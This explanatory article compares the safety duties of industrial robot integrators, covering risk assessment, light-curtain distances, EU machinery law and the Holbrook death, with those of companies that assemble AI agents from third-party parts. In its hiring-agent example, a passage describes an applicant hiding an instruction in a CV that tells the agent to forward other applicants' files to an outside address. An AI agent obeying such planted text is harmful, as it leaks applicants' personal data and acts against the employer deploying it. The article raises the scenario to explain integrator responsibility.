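# Safety Obligations of System Integrators Who Assemble AI from Third-Party Components

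## What a system integrator is, in a factory and in AI

Manufacturers sell an industrial robot arm as an unfinished machine. The buyer gets the jointed limb, its motors, a controller and a handheld unit for programming it. The arm has no gripper or welding torch, no set task, and no fence to keep people out of its reach. Somebody has to bolt it down, fit a tool, write a program, connect it to the machines on either side and put up the guards.

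A system integrator, or integrator for short, is a company that combines components made by other companies into a working product or installation. In a factory, these components include robot arms and sensors. Safety rules for industrial robots make the integrator responsible for assessing the risks of the finished installation, however safe each component is. Software companies now assemble AI products in a similar way, from components such as AI models and software tools.

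EU law calls the unfinished arm "partly completed machinery", which the new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines as an assembly that "cannot in itself perform a specific application" and whose only purpose is to become part of a machine. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of small robot arms, puts its products in this class. They carry no CE mark, the sign by which a manufacturer indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Each comes with a declaration of incorporation, in which the maker states which safety requirements the product meets.

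The maker's part of the job mostly ends there. Universal Robots warns on a page of the arm's manual, *Integration and Responsibility*, that the manual does not cover designing or installing a robot application. According to that page, the person or company integrating the arm must assess the risks of the complete system, add safeguards where needed, choose the safety settings in the software, validate the result, write instructions for use, keep the paperwork and put its own contact details on the installation.

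### Who fills the role

*Safety of machinery — Integrated manufacturing systems — Basic requirements* (2007), from ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, covers more than robots. It defines the integrator as the entity that designs, provides, manufactures or assembles a group of linked machines and is "in charge of the safety strategy", including the protective measures and the connections between the control systems. (A replacement, *Safety of machinery — Integration of machinery into a system — General requirements*, had reached its final draft by mid-2026.) OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at the US workplace safety regulator, similarly describes a robot integrator as a business that assumes responsibility for designing, building and integrating the equipment for a particular application, "either directly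 or through a subcontractor", so under that wording a firm that contracts out the wiring is still the integrator.

The definitions describe a role that several kinds of company can hold. The robot maker sometimes does its own integration, and so does the customer, as when a factory buys an arm and has its own engineers integrate it. ISO notes in its definition that the integrator may be the user, and OSHA holds that employers who integrate robots themselves should meet the integrator's requirements. European law has the same effect because its definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. A factory that builds its own robot installation therefore cannot claim that the arm's maker is the manufacturer of the whole installation.

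An integrated system has to be examined as a whole even when its parts are good because, as ISO said in 2007, it is a new and different machine, and more than its parts combined. In one accident described in the OSHA manual, a worker walked into a robot's working area while the robot was running automatically, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a safety pole. OSHA lists two possible causes: the perimeter guarding let the worker in, and the pole stood where it created a crushing hazard. Both are faults in how the robot was installed, not in the arm.

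The task matters as much as the layout. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current standard for robot installations, gives the example of two handling jobs, in which a small hot metal bolt is harmful and a large box of paper tissues is not. Vendors often advertise "collaborative robots" that can work beside people without a fence, but the standard avoids the term on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is gentle enough to work next to someone while it moves tissues can be dangerous once a customer fits it with a knife.

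The same standard distinguishes three things that people loosely call "the robot". The robot itself is the arm with its controller and programming unit. A robot system also includes a tool and any sensors and equipment the tool needs. A robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery, which makes it a complete machine. Integrators start with a robot and hand over a robot cell, which is the application together with its safeguards, installed for its task.

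### The chain behind an AI product

A foundation model, such as a large language model, is an AI model that its maker trains for many uses and that other companies build into their products. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the legal definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of "downstream systems or applications".

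Language models are general because of how they are trained. An older kind of AI system learns one task from examples with known answers, such as which past borrowers repaid their loans. A language model learns by filling in missing words across an enormous amount of text, and in the process builds an internal representation that is useful for tasks nobody trained it on. A second company can then fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on its own examples, without knowing how the first company built it. As Wang and colleagues point out, the builders of the original model also need not know who will adapt it or for what purpose. The same model may be used to rank job candidates, draft contracts and write children's stories, and these uses can go wrong in very different ways.

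A general-purpose model is only partly like a robot arm. The arm counts as partly completed machinery because it cannot yet perform any specific application, whereas the ability to perform a great many is what makes a model general-purpose. Someone can type a question into a bare model and get an answer, but the model still lacks a purpose and the limits and checks suited to it.

An AI agent is a product in which a model takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies three features that set agents apart from chatbots. The user sets the goal, but the system works out the steps and changes them as new information comes in. The system can use other AI systems and software tools. It also acts directly on the outside world, for instance by starting a transaction or making a payment.

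A typical AI agent depends on several companies. A model developer trains the foundation model. A cloud host, which may be the same company, runs the model on its servers and sells access. Other suppliers provide tools and connectors, which are small programs that let the model search a database or use a calendar. The integrator combines these into a product with a particular job. A deployer, usually a business or public body, uses the product in its own work. That work affects other people, who may have had no say in any of these choices.

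In the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The model developer is the provider of the model, and the integrator may become the provider of the finished system under conditions the act sets out. Reed and colleagues find this vocabulary unhelpful because it has no separate word for the companies in the middle, which adapt a model to a narrower use. They call those companies "deployers" and the act's deployers "users".

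Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, also describe who knows what along the chain. Developers know their models' limitations and how they tend to fail, but not what customers will do with them. The companies in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they fit the model to the setting in which harm would occur. The businesses that use the product understand their own purposes best, but may never hear about weaknesses that someone further up the chain found. Some risks come from the way two suppliers' technologies interact, and may not show until the product is in use. Knowledge is divided in factories too. ISO remarked in 2007 that a machinery integrator needs the cooperation of entities "who individually know only a part of the whole", though it went on to name one party as the one in charge.

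### A palletising cell and a hiring agent

Two invented but ordinary products show how this works in practice.

The first is a palletising cell. A food company hires an integrator to build a system that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets. The integrator buys an arm, a gripper, a conveyor and a light curtain, each from a different supplier. The light curtain is a pair of posts with light beams between them, and it stops the robot when anything breaks a beam. Suppose every component works exactly as its maker specified. Full pallets still have to pass through the beams to leave the cell, so the integrator sets the curtain to ignore interruptions for the few seconds a pallet takes to pass, which engineers call muting. If a worker can slip in beside the pallet during those seconds, the worker is standing next to a moving arm with no protection. The hazard comes from the combination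 of the exit route, the timing and the curtain, so someone could read all four suppliers' manuals without finding it.

The other product is an agent that screens job applications, which a software company, the integrator, wants to sell to employers. The company rents a foundation model, paying for each piece of text the model processes and never holding a copy. It downloads an open-source agent framework, which is freely available code that feeds text to the model, picks out the actions the model proposes and carries them out. The framework's maintainers may have no contract with the company. The company also adds an email connector so that the agent can open a mailbox, read CVs and send replies. The finished agent ranks applicants against the job description and writes to them. The employer that buys it is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected persons.

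This assembly, too, can go wrong even when every part works as its maker intended. Because the model follows written instructions and the connector sends mail on command, an applicant can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to forward everyone else's applications to an outside address, and the agent may do it. The ranking may also put one group of applicants at a disadvantage, which testing the framework or the connector would not reveal. If the employer's own IT staff put the same three parts together, the employer is both integrator and deployer, like the factory that installs its own arm.

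The two products put different people at risk. ISO's robot standards cover workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the machine are working adults. An integrator can train them and fence the arm off from everyone else. Job applicants are untrained members of the public. There is no machine to fence off from them, and some will not know that an agent is reading their letters.

### Law, standards and contracts

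The duties to compare come from three places, and they do not all bind in the same way.

For the palletising cell, machinery law sets binding safety requirements, and machinery standards describe in technical detail how to meet them. The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the European Commission, and until then a 2006 directive remains in force. The standards are voluntary, but OSHwiki, an online reference work from the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that if a manufacturer uses a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that the product complies with the law. Contracts can also make a standard binding. In the United States, OSHA notes, employers typically write the robot standards into the statement of work for an integration contract, then check compliance when they accept the installation.

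The EU AI Act is a binding law that regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Its heaviest duties apply to AI systems in categories it designates as high-risk. Recruitment is one of these categories, according to the law firm Shumaker in *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the hiring agent very likely falls under these duties.

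In July 2026 the EU published a regulation that amends both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postpones the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to allow the necessary standards and support measures to be put in place first. For now, the hiring agent's integrator has less guidance from both law and technical standards than the palletising cell's integrator.

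Platform terms are the contracts and usage policies under which a model developer or cloud company supplies a model. They set out what the integrator may build and which precautions it must take. They bind the companies that accept them, but a rejected applicant is not a party to them and will probably never see them.

Robot standards make the integrator responsible for assessing the whole system. It is less clear who should do this when a company assembles an AI product from parts that others made. For the hiring agent, there are at least three candidates: the software company that chose the parts, the developer that knows the model, and the employer that knows the job. Reed and colleagues think it would be a mistake to give any one of them full responsibility, because that party would have to answer for things it can't see or control.

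## How a robot integrator assesses and reduces risk

The palletising cell's integrator takes its method from ISO 12100, a 2010 standard that sets out a procedure for assessing and reducing risk on any machine. More specialised standards build on it. ISO 13855 covers how far light curtains and other safeguards should be from a danger. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1 applies to the bare robot, which the maker sells as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 (2025) applies to the finished application and cell. Where Part 2 differs from the general standards, ISO gives Part 2 precedence for machines built to it.

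Under ISO 12100, the integrator sets the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each one and decides whether that risk is low enough. If it is too high, the integrator changes something and repeats the steps, because the change may have introduced a new hazard.

### Limits and foreseeable misuse

Setting the limits means writing down what the cell is for. The food company's limits might be sealed cardboard boxes of up to 12 kg, one size of pallet, eight boxes a minute, two trained operators per shift and a dry hall at normal temperature. Every later judgement depends on these limits. For example, the arm takes longer to stop with a heavier box, and letting in untrained visitors changes who might be standing near it.

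The limits must also cover misuse. ISO applies Part 2 to the intended use and to specified misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator". In a packing hall, that includes shortcuts such as reaching in to straighten a crooked box, wedging a gate open or climbing over a low fence. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance paper from the German accident insurers, draws on tests in which people worked beside a simulated robot in virtual reality. Cautious operators kept extra distance from the monitored area. Others worked out the most efficient route and accepted that they would trip the sensor, as long as they lost little output. The integrator needs to plan for both groups.

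The integrator can also use the limits to see which hazards the robot standard does not cover. Part 2 excludes hazards from hygiene requirements, from freezer use outside the maker's specifications, and from mounting the arm on a mobile platform. A food company could easily need a robot that meets hygiene requirements or works under those freezer conditions, and its integrator would then have to find other standards for those hazards or work from ISO 12100 alone.

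### From tasks to risks

Next the integrator goes through the cell task by task. Besides the stacking of boxes, people will clear jams, teach the arm a new stacking pattern, replace worn suction cups on the gripper, clean the floor and repair the conveyor. For each task the integrator works out who is where, what can move, and what happens if something fails. For example, a box may drop when the gripper loses its vacuum, or a colleague may restart the cell while someone is still inside it, out of sight behind a full pallet.

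Tasks outside normal operation deserve most of the attention. OSHA notes on its robotics page that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when a worker may be inside the arm's reach. Part 2 requires protection for people doing all of these tasks, and it has separate provisions on loss of power, unexpected start-up, trapping and muting. It also has an annex of significant hazards, but ISO warns that no complete list is possible because the sources of hazards are "frequently unique to each robot application". An integrator therefore also needs to look for hazards that the annex doesn't list.

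ISO 12100 then breaks each risk into the severity of the possible harm and its likelihood. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way. In the palletising cell, a worker might enter beside a full pallet while the curtain at the exit is muted. The arm could crush that worker, so the severity is high. Exposure is low if people pass the exit only a few times a shift. Escape is unlikely because the arm moves quickly and the pallet blocks the way back.

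Engineers turn such judgements into a requirement for the safety controls. Under a companion standard, ISO 13849-1, they give severity, exposure and avoidability one of two values each, and the combination determines the required "performance level", from a (lowest) to e (highest). Serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of escape lead to level d, at which controls must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The integrator no longer decides all of this, because the 2025 edition of Part 2 has a mandatory annex of about twenty pages on how reliable the safety functions must be.

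The inputs remain estimates. ISO 12100 prescribes no scale, and other methods grade the same injuries differently. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* scores severity in finer steps: startling the operator counts as 1, a cut or bruise that needs treatment as 4, and a deep cut or light burn as 5 or 6. Two competent assessors can score the same cell differently, particularly on exposure, which depends on habits that workers have not yet formed while the integrator is still designing the layout.

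### Reducing risk in a fixed order

Under ISO 12100, the integrator reduces a risk first through safer design, then through safeguards, and then through information for the people who use the machine. This order favors measures that depend less on equipment working and people acting correctly. A design change protects people whatever they do. A safeguard protects them only while it works and nobody bypasses it. A warning sign helps only someone who reads it, remembers it and has time to act.

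Here is how that order might apply to the pallet exit:

- **Design.** The integrator can add another stacking station, so that the arm works at the far side of the cell whenever a full pallet leaves. A worker who slips in during those seconds then finds no moving arm within reach. Another option is to narrow the exit until the pallet fills it. That closes the gap, but it also creates a place where a moving pallet can crush a hand against the frame, so the integrator has to assess the exit again.
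- **Safeguards.** The integrator can add sensors that allow muting only when a real pallet is in position, and a timer that ends it after a few seconds. Fences, a gate that stops the arm when it opens, and the light curtain itself also belong here.
- **Information.** Whatever risk is left goes into signs, floor markings, training and the instruction handbook.

The German tests give integrators some reason not to start from the bottom of that list, though they will be tempted to when short of time, because a sign costs almost nothing. The tests suggested that floor markings alone may not keep people out of a monitored zone, but that markings work well when combined with a warning area, where a person gets a signal before the robot stops.

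### Where to put the light curtain

A light curtain does not hold anyone back. When something breaks a beam, the curtain sends a signal, the control system passes it on and the arm brakes, and all this time the person keeps moving. The curtain therefore has to stand far enough away that the arm stops before the person gets there. Until recently ISO 13855 gave the distance as

S = (K × T) + C

S is the distance in millimetres from the curtain to the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from when a beam is broken to when the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it. For curtains with a resolution of 40 mm or finer, Datalogic's *Photoelectric Devices for Safety*, a sensor maker's guide, gives C as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the resolution, meaning the width of the smallest object sure to block a beam.

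Suppose the cell takes 0.3 seconds to stop and the curtain has a resolution of 30 mm. Then C is 8 × 16, or 128 mm. The calculation starts with a K of 2000 mm per second, the speed of a reaching hand:

S = (2000 × 0.3) + 128 = 728 mm

That is more than 500 mm, and beyond 500 mm the standard lets the integrator use walking speed, 1600 mm per second, since a person that far away has to step forward and not merely reach:

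S = (1600 × 0.3) + 128 = 608 mm

If the slower speed gives a distance below 500 mm, the integrator must use 500 mm. With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, for instance, the two calculations would give 528 and 448 mm, so the distance would have to be 500 mm.

A new edition of ISO 13855, published in 2024, has replaced the one that contains this formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the new version:

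S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is the furthest a person can reach past the curtain, whether over, through or under it. Z adds distance to allow for factors such as measurement error, reflections and brakes that lose force. According to DGUV, the old C corresponds to the new figure for reaching through the curtain. The 128 mm appears to carry over unchanged, because DGUV gives the reach for sensors with a resolution between 40 and 55 mm as 12 × (d − 40) + 208, and the old formula also gives 208 mm at 40 mm. So 608 mm is still right for the example if Z is zero and nobody can reach further over the curtain than through it; otherwise the distance is longer.

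Most of the 608 mm comes from T, and T depends on figures from the makers of the parts. One light curtain in Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* responds in 0.0069 seconds, so the control system and the arm's brakes account for nearly all of the 0.3 seconds. The integrator did not design the brakes and cannot improve them. Robot makers publish stopping times for particular loads, speeds and arm positions. Each extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm, so if the arm really needs 0.4 seconds with a full box at full stretch, a curtain at 608 mm is 160 mm too close. For new machinery, Pilz says the integrator can either add up the response time of the safety devices, the stopping time of the machine and a tolerance, or measure T on the finished cell ten times and use the highest reading.

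The sensor matters as well. DGUV works through an example of a robot guarded from above by a camera or 3D scanner, again with T at 0.3 seconds and walking speed. Set beside the light curtain, the results are these:

| Sensor | Smallest object it reliably detects | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain (the palletising example) | 30 mm | 608 mm |
| 3D sensor (DGUV) | 55 mm | 973 mm |
| 3D sensor (DGUV) | 70 mm | 1450 mm |
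| 3D sensor (DGUV) | 200 mm | 1580 mm |

The distance jumps between 55 and 70 mm because a sensor with 55 mm resolution typically detects an arm from the elbow upwards, so only a hand and forearm can get past it unnoticed. A whole outstretched arm might get past a 70 mm sensor. A buyer who switches to a sensor with slightly coarser resolution could need almost half a metre more floor space.

The integrator designs the layout, which no supplier's data sheet contains. The integrator measures the 608 mm from the edge of the danger zone, which in this cell depends on how far the arm, the gripper and an overhanging box can reach, including the distance they travel while braking. Under the new edition, the calculation must include any movement of the danger point towards the person after they break the beam. The integrator also decides the height of the lowest beam. For sensors used only to detect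 a whole body, DGUV gives a limit of 200 mm above the floor, or 300 mm if the risk assessment shows that nobody is likely to crawl under.

A curtain at the correct distance of 608 mm leaves a strip wide enough for an adult to stand in. Someone who has stepped through the curtain no longer blocks its beams, so if the arm could restart as soon as the beams were clear, it could do so with a person inside. The integrator therefore needs an interlock that keeps the arm still until somebody presses a reset button, placed outside the danger area where there is a clear view of it. The distance calculation also assumes that the curtain is on. During muting, the curtain provides no protection, even at 608 mm.

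### Why a robot cannot be collaborative by itself

The food company might prefer to skip the fence and buy an arm that vendors advertise as safe to work beside. Many of these arms use power and force limiting, which means they stop when they meet unexpected resistance. The company could not rely on the arm alone, because according to ISO only the application can be validated as collaborative.

Whether a blow injures someone depends on the speed of the arm, the weight and corners of the box, the edges of the gripper, the part of the body it meets, and whether the person can recoil or is pinned against something solid. Part 2 has limits for both kinds of contact, taken from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The maker of the arm doesn't know what the box, the gripper or the surroundings will be, so it cannot test any of this in advance, and the integrator would have to take the measurements.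 ISO notes that the safety functions that make a collaborative application possible may be in the robot, a separate protective device, or both.

Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that fences are one of several ways to safeguard a robot cell, alongside scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions. Roberta Nelson Shea works for Universal Robots and led the ISO group that wrote the specification on human-robot collaboration. For 12 kg boxes at eight a minute, the contact limits would probably force the arm to move so slowly that the food company would choose the fence.

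### Validation and handover

Before handing over the cell, the integrator has to verify and validate it. Verification compares the cell with its design, for example by confirming that the curtain stands where the drawing shows it. Validation tests whether the finished cell protects people in use. For the palletising cell, that would include measuring the stopping time with the heaviest permitted box, passing a 30 mm rod through the beams at several heights, and having someone try to get in beside a moving pallet with the arm disabled. Part 2 has a chapter on verification and validation, an annex of some 35 pages on methods, and separate provisions for guards, the settings of safety functions and the limits on contact force.

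Settings have their own provision because they are easy to get wrong and to change. The arm's controller needs the weight of the load and the exact position of the tool. If an engineer enters 5 kg for a 12 kg box, every component still works as its maker specified, but the controller uses the wrong weight to plan and monitor the arm's movement.

Finally, Part 2 requires the integrator to give the customer an instruction handbook for the whole cell, covering its intended use, installation, settings, emergencies, maintenance and dismantling. Nelson Shea advises buyers to read this chapter of the standard because it describes everything they should receive from the integrator. The handbook must also state the limits set at the start. The employer has to learn from it that 608 mm is correct for boxes of up to 12 kg, because its staff may later decide to stack heavier ones.

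### How binding the standards are

In the European Union, a machine built to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law only once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An integrator may meet the law by another route, but then has to demonstrate safety without that presumption. Nelson Shea expects the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 to be withdrawn, probably in spring 2027, and tells robot manufacturers to comply with the new edition by then. Part 1 of the new edition requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few in the old one.

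The United States adopts the ISO text as a national standard, R15.06, which the trade body A3 (the Association for Advancing Automation) publishes. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) described work on a matching new edition. R15.06 is voluntary. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, quoted OSHA's statement that it had no specific standards for the robotics industry. The agency relies on general rules, including every employer's legal duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. A published standard is good evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. That duty rests mainly on the factory that runs the cell. The integrator's obligation to follow R15.06 usually comes from the customer's contract, so a customer who does not know the standard may never ask for it.

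Nelson Shea writes that many factories buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and may not think that Part 2 applies to them. It does, because the factory is then the integrator. But these factories have no integration contract that could require the standard and no outside integrator to tell them about it.

### What accident records can show

Robot-related deaths are rare. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, reports 41 in the United States between 1992 and 2017, or between one and two a year. Most of the workers died when a robot struck or crushed them.

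Serious injuries are more frequent. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA and found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The finger amputations are consistent with workers reaching into a cell to fix something small. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents, which mostly broke legs and feet. Employers have to file these reports only when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye, so the count leaves out minor injuries and near misses.

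South Korea's figures are higher, but they come from a different reporting system. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which an operator was hurt during robot-related work, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Compensation claims also include milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* attributes 57.9% of claims to contact with objects and equipment and 20.6% to overexertion and similar bodily strain. An assessment that concentrates on the moving arm can easily miss strain. The claims cost more than $8.3 million in total. In 75.7% of them, the worker was sharing a workspace with a robotic arm in a collaborative application. That share is hard to interpret as a measure of risk without knowing how many people worked that way. Some of the claims also date from before force-limited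 arms were widely sold, so the category probably includes more than the products that vendors call collaborative robots.

All these figures are limited as evidence about risk assessment itself. An injury report describes what happened to the worker, but seldom whether anybody had assessed the cell, how well, or which hazards they decided to address only with a warning sign. The counts also cannot show how many accidents risk assessment has prevented. Court records give more detail about single cases, and one American case concerns exactly the kind of hazard that an integrator is supposed to find.

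### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a car parts factory in Michigan. On 7 July 2015 she was working on a line that made trailer hitch assemblies when a robot from a neighbouring section entered hers. According to her husband's lawsuit, as Courthouse News reported it, the robot was placing a hitch assembly and crushed her head against another one already in the fixture.

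The line had a procedure for this sort of job, according to Alexander and Stegmaier, two lawyers who analysed the case on a product liability blog. A technician was to press a button, wait for a green light, enter through a security door and lock that door open. Pressing the button switched off the robots in that area and raised the walls around it to keep out robots from elsewhere. Holbrook instead climbed over a wall with none of these protections active. The employer was also at fault. OSHA found that the factory was not using lockout, the practice of cutting a machine's power and physically locking it off before work begins, and fined the company $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing.

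Her husband sued five companies in 2017. Three had made robots or welding equipment. The other two were Prodomax, the integrator that had designed, built and installed the line, and Flex-N-Gate, the parent company of Holbrook's employer. The makers of the parts dropped out of the case. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) reports that one maker's engineer inspected the site and swore that none of the company's robots stood near the accident, and the judge dismissed the claim before the exchange of evidence had begun. Flex-N-Gate left in September 2021, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Michigan's product liability statute displaced the negligence claims, and the estate agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under it. That left Prodomax as the only defendant.

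Prodomax argued that Holbrook's misuse of the line barred the claim. Under the Michigan statute, misuse does not bar a claim if it was reasonably foreseeable, and the judge found that it was, mostly because the walls were easy to climb when they were down. Training workers to follow the procedure was not enough. Prodomax had foreseen that people would climb, and had installed the rising walls partly to make that harder. But the safeguard worked only after somebody pressed the button, and a person taking a shortcut was unlikely to press it. The ruling let the claim proceed without deciding whether the line's design was defective.

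The judge also had to decide whether the program that coordinated the robots counted as part of the product. Prodomax wanted it to, since that brought the case under the statute. The judge agreed that the programming was an integral part of the line, even though engineers had written it at the factory after the line was installed. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) reports a holding that software is a product and cautions that the case may be an outlier. But Alexander and Stegmaier point out that the judge ruled on programming only as a component of an assembly line, not by itself.

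Shortly after the accident, a new program began cutting power to every robot on the line whenever any zone door opened. This inexpensive change meant the technician no longer had to shut down the neighbouring robots. But Holbrook had come over a wall, so a door switch would not have detected her.

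## How European machinery law makes the assembler answer for the whole

In Europe, one company must sign for the whole installation before anyone uses it, and by signing, that company accepts responsibility for the result. In the Holbrook case, by contrast, the integrator became the only remaining defendant after about four years.

The rules that require this signature currently come from Directive 2006/42/EC, which works through each member state's national law. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply directly in every member state. A palletising cell that an integrator hands over before that date falls under the directive, and one handed over from then on falls under the regulation. Both laws separate the duties of a company that supplies an unfinished machine from those of the company that finishes it.

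### What each maker signs

The maker of a robot arm must assess the arm's risks and design it to meet the essential health and safety requirements in the regulation that apply to it. The maker is excused from any requirement that can be met only when the arm is built into a machine. For example, the maker can ensure that the brakes work, but keeping people out of the arm's reach depends on how and where the arm is installed.

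One of the two documents the integrator receives with the arm is the declaration of incorporation. It lists the requirements the arm fulfils, so the integrator can also use it to find those still open. The maker must state there that nobody may put the arm into service until someone has declared the final machine to be in conformity.

The other document is the assembly instructions, which set out the conditions for building the arm into a machine safely. Among other things, they must describe the tools that may be fitted, warn of misuse that experience shows might occur, explain how to free a blockage safely, and specify any spare parts that affect safety.

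The maker also has to compile technical documentation, including the risk assessment, drawings and test results, and keep it for ten years. The maker must show this file to authorities who give reasons for asking, but has no duty to show it to the integrator. An integrator who wants to know why the maker considered a certain failure unlikely has to ask, and the maker can refuse.

The integrator has more duties than its suppliers. It must make sure that someone carries out a risk assessment of the complete cell, following the same steps as ISO 12100, and design the cell according to the result. It then compiles its own technical documentation, including its suppliers' declarations and assembly instructions. It writes instructions for use, signs an EU declaration of conformity and fixes the CE mark to the cell. If it later has reason to believe that the cell doesn't comply, it must correct,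 withdraw or recall it, and tell the authorities if people are at risk.

| | Maker of the robot arm | Maker of the finished cell |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Those relevant to the arm, except any that only the assembler can meet | All that apply to the cell |
| Instructions | Assembly instructions, for the integrator | Instructions for use, for the customer |
| Signed declaration | Declaration of incorporation | EU declaration of conformity |
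| CE mark | No | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Ten years, for the authorities | Ten years, for the authorities |

The arm's maker and the integrator each sign under their "sole responsibility", the maker for the arm and the integrator for the whole cell. If the arm's brakes are badly designed, the maker has broken its own duty. But the integrator has still declared that the whole cell meets the requirements, and the regulation makes no exception for an integrator who trusted a supplier.

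Some parts of the cell arrive with their own CE marks. The light curtain is a "safety component", a part sold separately to protect people, and its maker must declare its conformity. A conveyor that can run by itself is probably a complete machine. Combining these two marked parts with a properly documented arm does not make the cell itself CE-marked. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union requires the manufacturer to assess how the components interact, which in this cell includes the muting at the pallet exit.

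For most machines, nobody outside the company checks this work beforehand. The regulation lists categories, such as certain saws, presses and vehicle lifts, for which the manufacturer may need a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries have approved to assess products. Industrial robots and palletising cells are not on the list, so the integrator assesses its own cell and signs the declaration of conformity. According to the recitals, the manufacturer is best placed to do the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail.

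That is a fair argument about knowledge, but it leaves out incentives. A company that has already built a cell would rather not discover that it fails. The regulation relies on later checks to correct for this. National authorities can order a company to fix or recall a machine, even one that meets every requirement but proves dangerous. Member states set the penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements.

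### When linked machines become one machine

Many factory machines feed one another, and it isn't obvious where one ends and the next begins. The boundary matters because every separate machine needs a declaration of conformity, and so does any group of machines that the law treats as one. Both the regulation and the directive treat a group as one machine if the machines in it are arranged and controlled to achieve the same end "so that they function as an integral whole".

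Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs turned that phrase into two tests in *Interpretation of the term "assemblies of machinery"* (2011), an official notice on the directive. The working group behind the notice consulted the market surveillance authorities, the accident insurers and the engineering industry's association, according to a web page of the same title from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

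The ministry first asks whether the machines have a production link. To have one, they must stand together as a connected unit, work towards a common goal such as making a certain product, and run under a common control system or common control devices. Without a production link, each machine remains separate and needs only its own declaration.

In law, a group of machines with a production link counts as one machine only if it also has a safety link. A safety link exists when something going wrong at one machine can cause a hazard at another, so that protecting people requires measures for the whole group.

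The palletising cell passes both tests. The feeding conveyor, the arm and the outgoing conveyor stand together, they all serve to produce full pallets, and one controller starts and stops them. They are also linked in safety. If a sensor on the outgoing conveyor sticks and signals a pallet that isn't there, the control system mutes the light curtain, and anyone can walk in and reach the moving arm. A fault on the conveyor can therefore endanger a person at the arm, so the integrator has to treat the cell as one machine, with one risk assessment and one CE mark.

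The machine that seals the cardboard boxes before they reach the cell also belongs to the production of full pallets, and the food company may well run it and the cell from the same line control. But if the sealing machine jams, the only effect on the arm is that no more boxes arrive. There could still be a small hazard where the two machines meet, for instance if someone can reach along the conveyor into the cell. The ministry says that the company must assess such an interface, and that the machines can remain separate if the risk there is low and a simple measure, such as a fixed guard, deals with it. A short tunnel over the belt would probably be enough.

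Neither a shared emergency stop nor the size of a plant by itself turns machines into an assembly, according to the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. Steelworks, power stations and chemical plants usually have a production link from one end to the other but no safety link, so their operators can often divide them into several smaller assemblies.

Companies have an incentive to argue that their machines are separate, because this avoids the paperwork for a large assembly. Under the German test, that incentive partly helps safety, because a company makes its case by installing guards that stop a hazard from spreading, and it must first examine the interfaces between machines. The robot that killed Holbrook entered her section from a neighbouring one, which is the kind of hazard the safety link is meant to cover.

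These tests do not bind courts outside Germany, and even there the notice only interprets the law. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) is also non-binding, and states that only the directive and the national laws that implement it are binding. A new guide for the regulation was still in draft in April 2026, according to the draft minutes of the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), and it too will be non-binding.

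### Who is the manufacturer if the contract does not say

When a group of machines counts as one machine, that machine must have a manufacturer. Under the regulation, the manufacturer is whoever makes a machine, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name. A company that builds a machine for its own use is also its manufacturer.

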